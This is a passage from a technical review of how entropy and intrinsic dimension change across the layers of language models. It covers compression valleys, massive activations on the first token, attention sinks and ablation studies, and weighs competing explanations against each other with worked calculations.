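Skean and colleagues tested the effect of prompt length using entirely random tokens. Normalised entropy grew more slowly than prompt length, and they infer that each extra token adds less unique information. This is weak evidence about the model, because normalised entropy cannot exceed 1 and has to level off in any network.

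### The information bottleneck explanation

The information bottleneck is a theory of what a good intermediate representation should keep. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the thing to predict and $Z$ the representation. The ideal $Z$ minimises

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets how much prediction matters relative to compression. Under this theory, a network should drop whatever does not help to predict $Y$.

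Skean and colleagues apply the idea to decoders. Pythia has to predict each token from the earlier ones, and in their account its middle layers prune non-local details, then its later layers expand the features that matter for the output. BERT processes the whole text at once and has less need to discard anything, which would explain its flat profile. The deeper valleys of larger models would then reflect a greater ability to separate relevant features from noise.

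*Does Representation Matter?* offers some support from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. Across subjects, lower entropy in Llama3-8B's middle layers went with higher accuracy (correlation −0.43). Mamba2-8B showed no such relationship, but its average accuracy was 26.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the differences in its accuracy between subjects were probably mostly chance.

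A more basic difficulty is that matrix-based entropy is not mutual information. Multiplying one coordinate of every vector by 1,000 would bring the entropy close to zero but lose no information, because dividing by 1,000 restores the original. Entropy also recovers near the output, which it could not do if it measured information about the text. Each layer computes its result from the token vectors of the layer before, so later layers cannot regain anything about the text that a middle layer has lost.

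This objection does not rule out a weaker version of the explanation, that the middle layers may make some details less prominent without erasing them. That version would still need evidence that next-token prediction is the cause, which Skean and colleagues looked for in image models.

### The comparison with image models

They examined five transformers that process an image as a sequence of square patches. ViT learns from labelled images. BEiT and MAE learn to reconstruct hidden patches, much as BERT fills in hidden words. DINOv2 learns to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image. AIM, the only autoregressive model of the five, predicts the next patch from the earlier ones.

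Classification accuracy on ImageNet-1k, a standard set of labelled photographs, rose through to the final layers in ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE. AIM, like Pythia, had an entropy valley in its middle layers and reached its best accuracy there. AIM was trained only on images, so the valley is not specific to text. Skean and colleagues go further and identify autoregressive training as the main cause.

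That step rests on a single autoregressive image model, AIM, which differs from the other four models in several ways. *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (2024), which introduced AIM, describes training with a causal mask, except among an initial group of patches that can all attend to one another. AIM also has extra prediction layers on top of the main network, meant to keep the network's features from becoming too specialised. Unlike the other four, it has no token that stands for the whole image. Any of these differences could affect the entropy, and so could differences in training data.

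### Does next-token prediction cause the valley?

Mamba, tested in the same study, fits this explanation least well. Like Pythia, it trained on the Pile to predict the next token. If next-token prediction were enough to produce a deep valley, Mamba should have one, but its curve is flatter. This suggests that a deep valley also requires something about transformers, perhaps attention.

A controlled experiment now suggests the same. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) used next-token prediction to train two decoders with 2 billion parameters and 40 layers on 100 billion tokens each. Every layer of the first works on 1,600 coordinates, while the layers of the second narrow to 480 coordinates three quarters of the way through and then widen again. When a narrow layer skips coordinates, the model copies them forward unchanged until a wider layer uses them.

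In the constant-width model, normalised entropy fell to nearly zero in the middle layers. In the variable-width model, it fell early on but not as far, and it stayed higher through to the end. The variable-width model also had a slightly lower loss (2.726 against 2.751), so a decoder can predict the next token well without a deep entropy valley.

Wu and colleagues measured the full stream, including the copied coordinates, which preserve some of the variety of earlier layers and may raise the entropy. But coordinates of ordinary size could not hide a single direction with 99% of the squared length, so the variable-width model probably has no direction that dominates to that degree.

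The causal mask may also contribute to the valley, since it nearly always accompanies next-token prediction. Rizwan and colleagues included KaLM, an embedding model built from Gemma 3 that lets every token attend to every other. Its entropy stays roughly constant with depth, whereas Gemma 3 has a valley. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean and colleagues measured two versions of Llama3 converted to attend in both directions. Entropy was higher than in Llama3 after unsupervised training, but lower after a further supervised phase. Removing the mask therefore does not reliably raise entropy, and the training that follows also affects it.

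Converted models are a poor test of the objective, because they can keep structure from their earlier training. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5 with two diffusion models, which learn to restore a corrupted text as a whole. LLaDA learned this way from the start, while Dream-7B began as Qwen2.5. In LLaDA's first 13 layers, token vectors hardly change direction from one layer to the next. Dream-7B does not show this pattern and closely follows Qwen2.5. The study did not measure entropy, but it shows that the objective can shape the layers of a new model and have much less effect on one that has already learned another task.

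The paired encoders and decoders from *Seq vs Seq* (2025) allow a cleaner test. They come in six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, and some versions switch from one objective to the other during training. Comparing entropy curves within these pairs would avoid many of the differences between Pythia and BERT. The encoder and decoder in each pair still differ in both attention mask and objective, so separating those two effects would take an additional model, such as one that fills in hidden words under a causal mask.

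Skean and colleagues themselves leave the causes of the compression to future research. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, note that the bottleneck hypothesis lacks causal evidence. They removed the compression from trained decoders by removing massive activations, without changing the training objective.

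## One oversized token and the entropy drop in early layers

The compression that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed from trained decoders depended on a single token. Within a few layers of the input, the vector of the first token, often BOS, grows to hundreds or thousands of times its original length. One such vector can bring the entropy of a whole text close to zero while the other vectors stay as varied as before. If this produces the compression valley, the drop in entropy is not evidence of the loss of detail that the bottleneck account is meant to explain.

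### Three curves that jump together

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K through six decoders: Pythia-410M, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-7B and Bloom-1.7B. After each layer they recorded the entropy, the length of the BOS vector and the sink rate. The sink rate is the share of attention heads in which the tokens of a text give BOS an average weight of at least 0.3.

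The BOS vector typically grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 somewhere in layers 0 to 5 (counting from zero). At about the same depth, the sink rate rose towards 1 and the entropy fell, staying low until the late layers. The depth of the jump depends on the model rather than the text, and in Pythia-410M it is always layer 5. Code, web prose and competition maths gave nearly the same curves as GSM8K. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3-70B, Qwen2-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, though on only one prompt.

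Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that layer-to-layer changes in BOS length and entropy had an average correlation of −0.9 across models, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The average correlation between changes in BOS length and changes in the next layer's sink rate was 0.58. Llama-3-8B weakens these averages and widens their spread because its BOS vector is very long after almost every layer, which leaves hardly any changes to correlate. In the other models, one or two large jumps dominate the calculation. A correlation near −0.9 is therefore mainly evidence that BOS length rises and entropy falls at the same layer, and gives little evidence about whether a vector twice as long would lower the entropy further.

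### Why one long vector forces the entropy down

The link between length and entropy is partly a matter of algebra. Let $x_0$ be the BOS vector and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ the other token vectors, all as rows of the representation matrix $X$. Write

$$M = \lVert x_0\rVert^2, \qquad R = \sum_{i\ne 0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\neq 0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$. The alignment $\alpha$ is 0 when every other token is perpendicular to BOS, and 1 when they all lie along the same line as BOS.

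Since $\sigma_1^2$ is the most squared length that the rows have along any one direction, the squared length along any chosen direction is a lower bound for it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues choose the direction of BOS itself, along which BOS has its full squared length $M$ and every other token has the square of its projection:

$$\sigma_1^2 \;\ge\; \sum_i \frac{\langle x_i, x_0\rangle^2}{\lVert x_0\rVert^2} \;=\; M + \sum_{i\neq 0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i \;=\; M + \alpha R .$$

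The total squared length is $M+R$. Dividing by it, and writing $c = M/R$, gives a lower bound on the anisotropy, which is the share $p_1$ of the largest direction:

$$p_1 \;\ge\; p = \frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R} = \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}.$$

The entropy bound follows from asking how varied the rest could be. If the matrix has rank $r$, the remaining share $1-p_1$ is spread over $r-1$ directions, and the entropy is highest when they all get the same amount. That highest value falls as $p_1$ rises above $1/r$, so as long as $p$ is at least $1/r$, it can stand in for $p_1$:

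$$H \;\le\; -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)+(1-p)\ln(r-1).$$

In the earlier example of a 100-token text, one vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. Suppose this vector is BOS, with a squared length of 1,000,000, and every other token has a squared length of 100. If the others are all perpendicular to BOS, then $\alpha = 0$, $R = 9{,}900$ and $p = 1{,}000{,}000/1{,}009{,}900 = 0.990$. The three terms of the bound are 0.010, 0.045 and 0.045, so the entropy is at most about 0.10 nats, compared with a maximum of 4.61 for 100 tokens. The effective dimension is therefore at most about 1.1 out of a possible 100.

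The proof does not depend on language or training, and any matrix with one dominant row has low entropy. High alignment would also lower entropy, even without a long vector, but in the trained models $\alpha R$ stays small compared with $M$ throughout the valley, so the low entropy there comes from the vector's length.

The bound depends only on the length of the BOS vector relative to the other token vectors, so entropy can drop even if BOS doesn't grow. This happens in Gemma-7B, where all token vectors are already very long when they leave the embedding table. The early layers shrink the other tokens while BOS keeps its length, and the late layers lengthen them again. Entropy therefore falls and then rises, as it usually does, without a sudden increase in the length of BOS.

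### Removing the write that creates the long vector

The algebra shows that a long BOS vector is enough for low entropy, but it leaves open whether the entropy would have fallen anyway. To find out, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stopped the vector from growing. At the layer where the massive activation appears, they left out what the MLP adds to BOS,

$$x_{\mathrm{BOS}}^{(\ell+1)} = x_{\mathrm{BOS}}^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}(x_{\mathrm{BOS}}),$$

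and let the model run normally otherwise. In Llama-3-8B, one such omission at layer 0 kept the BOS vector within a factor of two of the other tokens. The sink rate, normally 0.85 to 1.0, dropped to zero. The entropy stayed at about 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

The paper's text gives these entropies in bits, but its main entropy plots show normalised entropy, a fraction of the maximum. For a 100-token text, 0.4 to 0.5 of the maximum corresponds to between 6 and 10 directions, whereas 0.4 to 0.5 bits corresponds to about 1.4. The fraction is more plausible, since the worked example above comes out at 0.022 on that scale, close to Llama's 0.02. Even on that reading, the ablated model uses far fewer than 100 directions. Removing the massive activation removes the collapse, but the remaining tokens still have a lot in common.

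Some models build up their long vector in stages. The MLPs of layers 3 and 4 contribute to it in Qwen2-7B, and those of layer 0 and layers 5 to 7 do in Pythia-410M. Removing one stage's contribution restores part of the entropy, and removing all of them eliminates the compression. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues capped the entries of Pythia's BOS vector at various values, lower caps gave higher entropy and, less consistently, weaker attention sinks.

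These ablations are the strongest evidence against the bottleneck account of the early drop. Removing a few additions to one token's vector eliminates the entropy valley, while the training objective and the weights stay the same. Training could still have produced those additions because compression helps prediction, but showing this would require evidence of a benefit, which the entropy curve does not provide.

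The case is weaker for attention sinks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that sinks sometimes persist after the compression has gone, and they ablated only selected layers in a few models. They also expect that decoders may behave differently if they lack a BOS token, have sinks at other positions or encode position differently.

### Where the long vector comes from and how it disappears

How an MLP can lengthen one vector a thousandfold and leave its neighbours alone is the subject of work by Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. In Llama-style models the MLP multiplies two linear transformations of its input, one of which first goes through a smooth gating function. For the tokens concerned, that function hardly changes its input, so each output coordinate $k$ is approximately quadratic in the normalised input $h$:

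$$\mathrm{FFN}(h)_k \approx h^\top S_k h \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top h)^2 .$$

The second step holds for a few coordinates whose matrix $S_k$ has one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ much larger than the rest. These coordinates share nearly the same eigenvector $s$, so they become large together. Because normalisation gives all inputs the same length, the output depends only on an input's angle to $s$. An input with a cosine of 0.9 to $s$ produces 81 times the output of one with a cosine of 0.1.

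The first token reaches the direction $s$ because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and the trained weights turn the result towards $s$. Sun and colleagues put every vocabulary item of seven Llama and Qwen models in first position, and more than 98% of them in each model developed massive activations. The first token does not have to be BOS, so the effect also appears in models whose tokenizers add none. Full stops and line breaks sometimes reach $s$ in the same way, because some heads in early layers make them attend mostly to themselves.

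Afterwards the long vectors are almost parallel, with cosines close to 1. This partly addresses a limitation that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues acknowledge, which is that their theorem allows for only one massive row. If a second token in the worked example became as long as BOS and pointed the same way, it would raise $\alpha$ to 0.99 and $p$ slightly, to 0.995.

The layers in between add only 0.1% to 1% of what these coordinates already hold, so the large values stay in the residual stream. Near the output, one or a few sublayers write values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The table gives the layers where each event happens, counted from 1.

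| Model | Layers | Large values appear | Large values cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39, 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4, 5 | 27, 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35, 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

Cancellation this late would keep the curve flat until a sharp rise in the last layer or two, but many measured curves recover sooner. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found that the other tokens' vectors gradually grow longer from about 40 to 60% of the way through the network. In the worked example, if the 99 ordinary vectors triple in length and BOS does not change, the highest possible entropy rises from 2% to only 14% of the maximum. If they grow tenfold, it reaches 65%. The ordinary vectors can lengthen over many layers before the entropy rises much, which fits a recovery that begins late and then goes quickly.

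### Does the long vector serve to limit mixing?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think the massive activation helps attention heads limit how much they mix information across tokens. Attention averages information across tokens, and too much averaging would make all the token vectors alike. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head can't give every token zero weight, but it can put most of its weight on BOS. The value vector for BOS is close to zero, so the head then adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The massive activation makes the BOS vector nearly the same in every text after normalisation, which gives the heads a fixed target.

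From this they propose three phases, which they call mix, compress and refine. In roughly the first fifth of the network, the heads spread their attention widely and tokens exchange information. The massive activation then appears, most heads attend to BOS, and mixing largely stops until about 85% of the depth. In the last phase, BOS no longer dominates and many heads attend sharply to the current token or the one before it, so that each vector can specialise for its own prediction. They also connect the phases with the depths at which performance on different tasks peaks.

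The attention measurements support the account fairly well. The average entropy of the attention weights, which measures how widely attention is spread across tokens, starts at 0.7 to 0.75 and falls to between 0.3 and 0.4 after the first few layers. Only Bloom returns to broad attention at the end of the network. It is also the only one of the models without rotary position encoding. Rotary encoding makes it easier for an attention head to pick out a token at a fixed distance, such as the previous one.

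The word "compress" is harder to justify, because the dominant direction in the middle phase belongs to the first token. In a decoder, that token's vector doesn't depend on later tokens, so it would be the same for a recipe and a legal contract that began with the same token. This is hard to square with the claim that a few dominant directions preserve the high-level context. Whatever the middle layers keep about a text must be in the small remainder of the squared length.

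Sinks may not need massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter decoders from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, varying how each model normalises its vectors. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures how well each model predicts text (lower is better).

| Normalisation | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each sublayer | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
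| Also after each sublayer | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| After each sublayer, with input normalisation for queries and keys only | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Bounded function of each coordinate instead | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

The largest activation shrinks by a factor of 7 to 40, while the sinks remain and the models predict as well as before or slightly better. Sun and colleagues conclude that large activations and sinks occur together because of design choices and that neither requires the other. They did not measure entropy in these models. The theorem suggests that the entropy valley should become shallower to the extent that the first token's length falls relative to the rest. An entropy curve for each row of the table would test this directly.

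Another of their experiments gives more support to the idea that heads need a way to do nothing. When each head had a gate that could scale down its output depending on the current token, both the sinks and the massive activations nearly disappeared, with little increase in perplexity. Strong sinks remained when the gates could not respond to the current representation. We would expect these results if heads without such gates attend to BOS to switch off their output.

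Each attention head in GPT-OSS already has a learned score that can absorb attention weight without adding anything to the output, yet the models still develop massive activations, BOS sinks and low entropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suspect that the model also uses BOS to supply a constant bias, which the learned score cannot do. In the 20-billion-parameter version, the sinks appear and disappear from layer to layer, probably because layers that attend to the whole text alternate with layers that attend only to a window of nearby tokens. The off switch is therefore a reasonable explanation of the sinks, but it does not fully explain why one vector becomes so long.

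### What the entropy says about the other tokens

When BOS dominates, the entropy would barely change even if the other tokens collapsed completely. If the 99 ordinary tokens in the worked example all pointed in a single direction perpendicular to BOS, instead of in 99 different directions, the entropy would fall from 0.100 to 0.055 nats, or from 0.022 to 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues show that, averaged over 100 texts, the entropy bound nearly coincides with the measured values in Pythia-410M's middle layers. This match confirms that BOS dominates, but it doesn't show whether the ordinary tokens have collapsed. The bound assumes that the remaining share is spread evenly, but if the ordinary tokens had collapsed completely, the measured values would lie almost as close to the curve.

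One remedy is to rescale all token vectors to the same length before measuring. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) reports an intermediate layer with 1,024 coordinates in which one direction holds 99.5% of the variance. The layer's effective rank is 1.06 before rescaling and 309 after. This is consistent with the mild compression that Skean and colleagues found in Pythia's normalised vectors.

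Evidence that excludes BOS also suggests that there is no severe loss of dimension at the middle layer. When Li and Subramani measured only words in Llama-3.1-8B, the 90% count rose from the first layer to the middle one. However, they pooled words from thousands of sentences, so their results don't rule out some convergence within each sentence.

Centring, by contrast, leaves a single long token vector almost unchanged. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, centred the token vectors of each prompt and found that effective rank falls to a minimum inside the network and then rises in all 14 decoders tested, from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families. This pattern is widespread and also appears on multiple-choice questions. But the first token alone could produce it, so we can't tell from it whether the words of the question are compressed.

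Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *The Router Within*. They wanted to use the hidden vectors of Qwen3-32B to choose among skills, which are documents of instructions that an AI agent can load for a task. They looked for the layer with the lowest entropy, but first removed the longest token vector from each document to avoid measuring the sink. They plot the median entropy over 500 documents.

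Without that one token, the entropy rises through the first two thirds of the network. The remaining tokens therefore spread over more directions at the depths where the entropy of a full text is usually low, so in this model an early drop could only come from the removed token. The entropy then falls from 4.01 to 1.83 in a single layer, which is equivalent to going from about 55 directions to 6. It reaches its lowest point at layer 44 of 64 and recovers towards the output.

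This late collapse needs a separate explanation. The ordinary tokens may really converge in the late layers, but a second dominant direction would also lower the entropy. If one new direction took 70% of the squared length and the rest kept their previous spread, the entropy would fall from 4.01 to about 1.83. Removing only the longest vector would not prevent this drop if several tokens became oversized together.

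Qwen models are known to produce such tokens. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes tokens that behave normally for many layers until an MLP turns them into long vectors that point in almost the same direction as the first token's vector. These tokens are mostly digits, spaces, line breaks and punctuation, and they can occur anywhere in a text. In Qwen2.5-32B, which also has 64 layers, nearly all of them form at layer 38.

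The timing in Qwen3-32B itself fits less well. Wong and colleagues counted 33,727 secondary sinks in 30 long mathematical reasoning traces, and 98% of them formed at layers 7 to 9. That is far too early to explain a collapse near layer 44. The other 2% come to about 20 per trace, which could be enough if some form at the right depth and have long vectors. Skill documents also differ from mathematical reasoning traces. Chen and colleagues' curve shows no drop around layers 7 to 9, so secondary sinks may be rare in these documents, or their vectors may be too short at that depth to matter. Removing every token whose vector points in nearly the same direction as the first token's, instead of only the token with the longest vector, would show whether any of the late collapse remains.

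Chen and colleagues' retrieval results at least suggest that some large component interferes at layer 44. Layer 44 was the second-worst of 34 depths for finding the right skill when they compared raw vectors by cosine similarity, but the best of the six depths they tried when they trained two linear maps to do the comparison. Raw cosine similarity depends mostly on a dominant direction, which a linear map can suppress.

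For other models, removing a single token may well be enough. Wong and colleagues found no secondary sinks in Llama-3.1-8B or DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Hadfield saw the dimension drop from 1,200 to 200 in the DeepSeek model, where the ordinary sinks form at layer 2, early enough to account for the drop.

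## The rise and fall of intrinsic dimension across layers

An oversized first token can flatten a within-prompt curve, but keeping only the last token of each text excludes it. Last-token curves have a different shape, with intrinsic dimension rising in the first part of the network, peaking and then falling. In several decoders, the peak lies in the same layers as the entropy valley. The usual explanation is that the model completes its analysis of the text at the peak, then narrows its representation towards what the next-token prediction needs. There is a good deal of evidence for the first part of this explanation, but much less for the second.

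### A peak in five decoders

Cheng and colleagues studied OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. They took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three collections (novels, Wikipedia articles and the Pile) and split these into sets of 10,000. They then ran GRIDE on the last-token vectors of each set at every layer.

The estimated intrinsic dimension is of order 10, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. In four of the models the peak begins at about layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it comes later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models also have a second peak near the output, which is smaller than the first except in OLMo. Halving or doubling the neighbourhood size barely changed the curves. The team also tried sequences of 128 tokens with Pythia and OPT and got very similar results, so the short texts don't seem to create the peak.

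Counting principal components gives far larger numbers for the same kind of vectors. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Averaged over layers, the TwoNN estimate stayed around 10 regardless of model width, but the number of principal components needed for 99% of the variance grew in proportion to width, reaching the thousands in the larger models. A wider model therefore spreads its vectors over more linear directions, while the dimension of each vector's neighbourhood stays about the same. Doubts like those in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) suggest that the estimates may be wrong in absolute terms, but the change from layer to layer still needs an explanation.

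### What shuffling the text does

Cheng and colleagues repeated the measurement after shuffling all the tokens in a text collection and cutting the result into sequences. Shuffling keeps the word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning. Intrinsic dimension then stayed low at every layer. Untrained models have no peak either, and in Pythia the peak grows during training. The peak therefore depends on what the model has learned and on whether the text makes sense.

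The neighbourhood size could have biased the comparison, because they chose it separately for ordinary and shuffled text, and a larger neighbourhood can give a lower estimate. For Llama on novels, they used $k=32$ for ordinary text and $k=128$ for shuffled text. But for OPT they used $k=16$ for both on two of the three collections, and shuffling also lowers OPT's peak substantially, so the choice of neighbourhood size can't be the main reason for the drop.

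In a more controlled version, Lee and colleagues generated 17-word sentences from a fixed template with 12 open slots and 50 possible words for each, then shuffled the words within each sentence. The TwoNN estimate fell sharply, but the principal-component count rose. The representations of shuffled sentences thus spread over more linear directions than those of ordinary sentences, and only the local estimate shows them as simpler. Plotting effective rank instead might suggest that shuffling makes the representations richer.

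The result also reverses when the rows of the matrix change. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) ran GRIDE on all the tokens of one text at a time, using 2,244 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile. Intrinsic dimension again peaked in the early to middle layers of Llama, Mistral, Pythia and OPT. Shuffling the tokens of a passage raised the peak, and cutting the passage into smaller pieces before shuffling raised it further.

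They explain the lower peak of ordinary passages by the meaning that the tokens share, which reduces the number of ways they differ. *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains the across-prompt result by saying that the last tokens of shuffled texts have a lower dimension because they share less meaning. Shared meaning lowers the dimension in the first explanation but raises it in the second, so at least one of them is incomplete.

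A simpler account, which nobody has tested directly, might explain both results. The last token of a coherent text can carry the text's topic, its grammar and what has happened so far, all of which vary from one text to the next. After shuffling, the last token can carry little beyond the last few words. Within a single passage, every token shares the same topic, so the topic adds no variation. Shuffling weakens this shared context and lets the tokens differ more.

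The within-prompt peak and the entropy valley can occur at similar depths, as they do in Llama-3-8B, because the two measures weight the first token differently. Its oversized vector dominates the entropy but supplies only one of the 1,024 distance ratios in GRIDE, which uses one ratio per token.

### What the peak layers represent

To find out what changes at the peak, Cheng and colleagues used a measure called information imbalance. It tests whether texts that are neighbours in one layer, $A$, are also neighbours in another layer, $B$. Write $r^A_{ij}$ for the rank of text $j$ among the neighbours of text $i$ in layer $A$, so that the nearest has rank 1. Then

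$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2} \sum_{i,j\,:\,r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij}.$$

The sum adds up the ranks in $B$ of each text's nearest neighbour in $A$. The result is close to 0 if the nearest neighbours are the same in both layers, and close to 1 if the neighbours in $A$ have random ranks in $B$. Swapping $A$ and $B$ can change the value, because $A$ may predict neighbours in $B$ better than $B$ predicts neighbours in $A$, or vice versa. Cheng and colleagues treat values up to 0.1 as low. With 10,000 texts, 0.1 means that the nearest neighbour in $A$ has an average rank of 500 in $B$, so the threshold is fairly generous.

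The imbalance from each layer to the first layer peaks at about the same depth as the dimension does. Texts that are close together at that depth are often far apart at the input. Near the input, the last token's vector reflects little except the last token itself, so the result mainly shows that texts with different endings can be neighbours at the peak. The team's conclusion that the peak layers no longer contain the initial representation is a little too strong, because the ranks depend mostly on large differences between vectors, and information about the ending could survive in small ones.

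Results from trained classifiers, which can pick up small differences, support the idea of a change at the peak. For each layer, the team trained a small network with 200 hidden units on several tasks. Two of the tasks test surface features, namely a sentence's length and which of 1,000 words it contains. Accuracy on these drops before or during the rise in dimension. The other tasks depend on grammar or meaning. The network has to detect whether two neighbouring words are swapped, whether two clauses are swapped, or whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb. Accuracy on these tasks is at or near its maximum within the peak.

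In OPT, the peak comes about ten layers later than in the other models, and the gains on the grammar and meaning tasks also come later. This makes the link between them more convincing, because they should not shift together if each just happened at a typical depth in any network. The performance of simple classifiers for film review sentiment and toxic comments also levels off within the peak.

Different models also represent texts more similarly at the peak. The information imbalance between their peak layers is low, so texts that are neighbours in one model tend to be neighbours in another. Pythia and OPT have the highest-dimensional peaks, and neighbours in their peak layers predict neighbours in other models better than the reverse.

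Most of these results fit the description of the peak as a phase of "abstract" processing. But accuracy on grammar and meaning stays high after the peak, so the classifiers show where the information becomes available without linking it to a high dimension. Word identity also becomes easier to decode again in later layers. Rizwan and colleagues found that a text's wording influences the representation most near the middle-layer entropy low and shortly after it, where performance on meaning is weak. They measured different representations, but their result is a reason not to assume that all middle layers are free of surface detail.

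Better models may reach the peak sooner. Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, models whose peak started at an earlier layer tended to predict the next token better (rank correlation 0.65 between starting layer and average surprisal, the loss per token). Peak height correlated more weakly with surprisal (−0.46, p = 0.09). Each model supplies three of the 15 points, and OPT's unusually late peak may account for much of the correlation with starting layer.

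### Does meaning appear at the peak or after it?

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023). They worked mainly with ESM-2, an encoder trained on protein sequences, and Image GPT, which predicts images pixel by pixel. They averaged the token vectors within each input, then used TwoNN to estimate the dimension of the set of averages.

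In ESM-2, the intrinsic dimension climbs to 20 to 32 in the first third of the network, depending on model size. It then drops to 5 to 7, stays there for more than half of the layers, and rises again near the output. In Image GPT, the dimension peaks at 25 to 32, falls to about 22 at 40% of the network's depth, and in the two larger versions forms a second, shallower peak.

To find which layers encode meaning, they measured how often an input's nearest neighbours share its label. For proteins, a shared label means a distant common ancestor. The share of matching neighbours reached about 0.8 in the long stretch of layers where the dimension is low, but was only 0.4 in the last hidden layer. For images, which had 300 categories, the share was highest where the dimension was near its minimum after the first peak, reaching 0.35 in the largest model. They also tested Llama-2-70B, using the sentiment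 of sentences as the label. Its dimension had three peaks across the layers, and the share of matching neighbours was highest at the first minimum.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the disagreement comes partly from method, since Valeriani and colleagues averaged tokens and used neighbours instead of trained classifiers. The use of neighbours may well be enough to explain it. Suppose two equally common classes have means of +1 and −1 along one direction, with a standard deviation of 1. A trained classifier that uses this direction is right 84% of the time, and in a sample of 10,000 points the nearest neighbour belongs to the same class 78% of the time. If the data also vary along 50 unrelated directions, each with a standard deviation of 3, the best classifier still scores 84%, but the nearest neighbour belongs to the same class only slightly more than half the time.

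So a trained classifier can find meaning as soon as it is available, while neighbours match well only after other variation has shrunk. On this reading, information about meaning appears during the high-dimensional phase and dominates the distances once the dimension falls, so the two sets of results would describe consecutive stages of the same process. Running both tests on the same vectors at every layer would show whether they do.

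Brain recordings provide some evidence for the later stage. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used vectors for image captions to predict activity in the human brain. In both Qwen3 and the embedding model KaLM, the layers immediately after the last high-dimensional phase gave the best predictions.

### Longer texts and nested sentences

The peak also appears with longer texts. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, measured 100-word sequences in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Pythia-12B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen2.5-14B. Intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers of all six models, and peaked again near the output in OLMo-2, Pythia and Qwen. The classifier results were noisier than in the first study but again tended to be highest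 within the first peak.

They then compared sentences that differ in a single repeated word. "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" joins two clauses side by side, but replacing "and" with "that" puts the second clause inside the first. With four clauses, the nested version had a higher dimension in all six models, and the two curves usually separated at the peak or just before it. The gap was smaller with three clauses and slight or absent with two. Because both versions use the same nouns and verbs, vocabulary can't explain the difference.

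Other kinds of difficulty affect the dimension differently. Sentences that separate a subject from its verb, such as "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting", had a higher dimension than simpler versions mostly before the peak. After the peak, the two curves merged or crossed. A high dimension therefore doesn't correspond to one general kind of linguistic difficulty.

Baroni and colleagues also removed one layer at a time and recorded how often the model still predicted the same next word. In four of the six models, removing a layer from the peak noticeably reduced this rate for the nested sentences. This is causal evidence that these layers matter for nesting, but it doesn't show that their high dimension matters, because removing a layer removes everything it computes.

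### How dimension falls as models choose an answer

If the peak marks the analysis of the text, the fall could mark a decision about what comes next. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions in 28 models. The researchers measured intrinsic dimension at the last token before the answer. They also converted that token's vector at each layer into predictions over the vocabulary, using the model's own output step, to find the layer at which the correct answer letter becomes the most likely prediction.

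In many of the models, accuracy jumped shortly after the intrinsic dimension peaked. The pattern was clear on COPA, a test of cause and effect, where the dimension fell as accuracy rose. On science questions from MMLU, the dimension curve was flatter. Putting more solved examples in the prompt lowered the dimension at the last layer, as one would expect if the examples clarify the task and the answer format.

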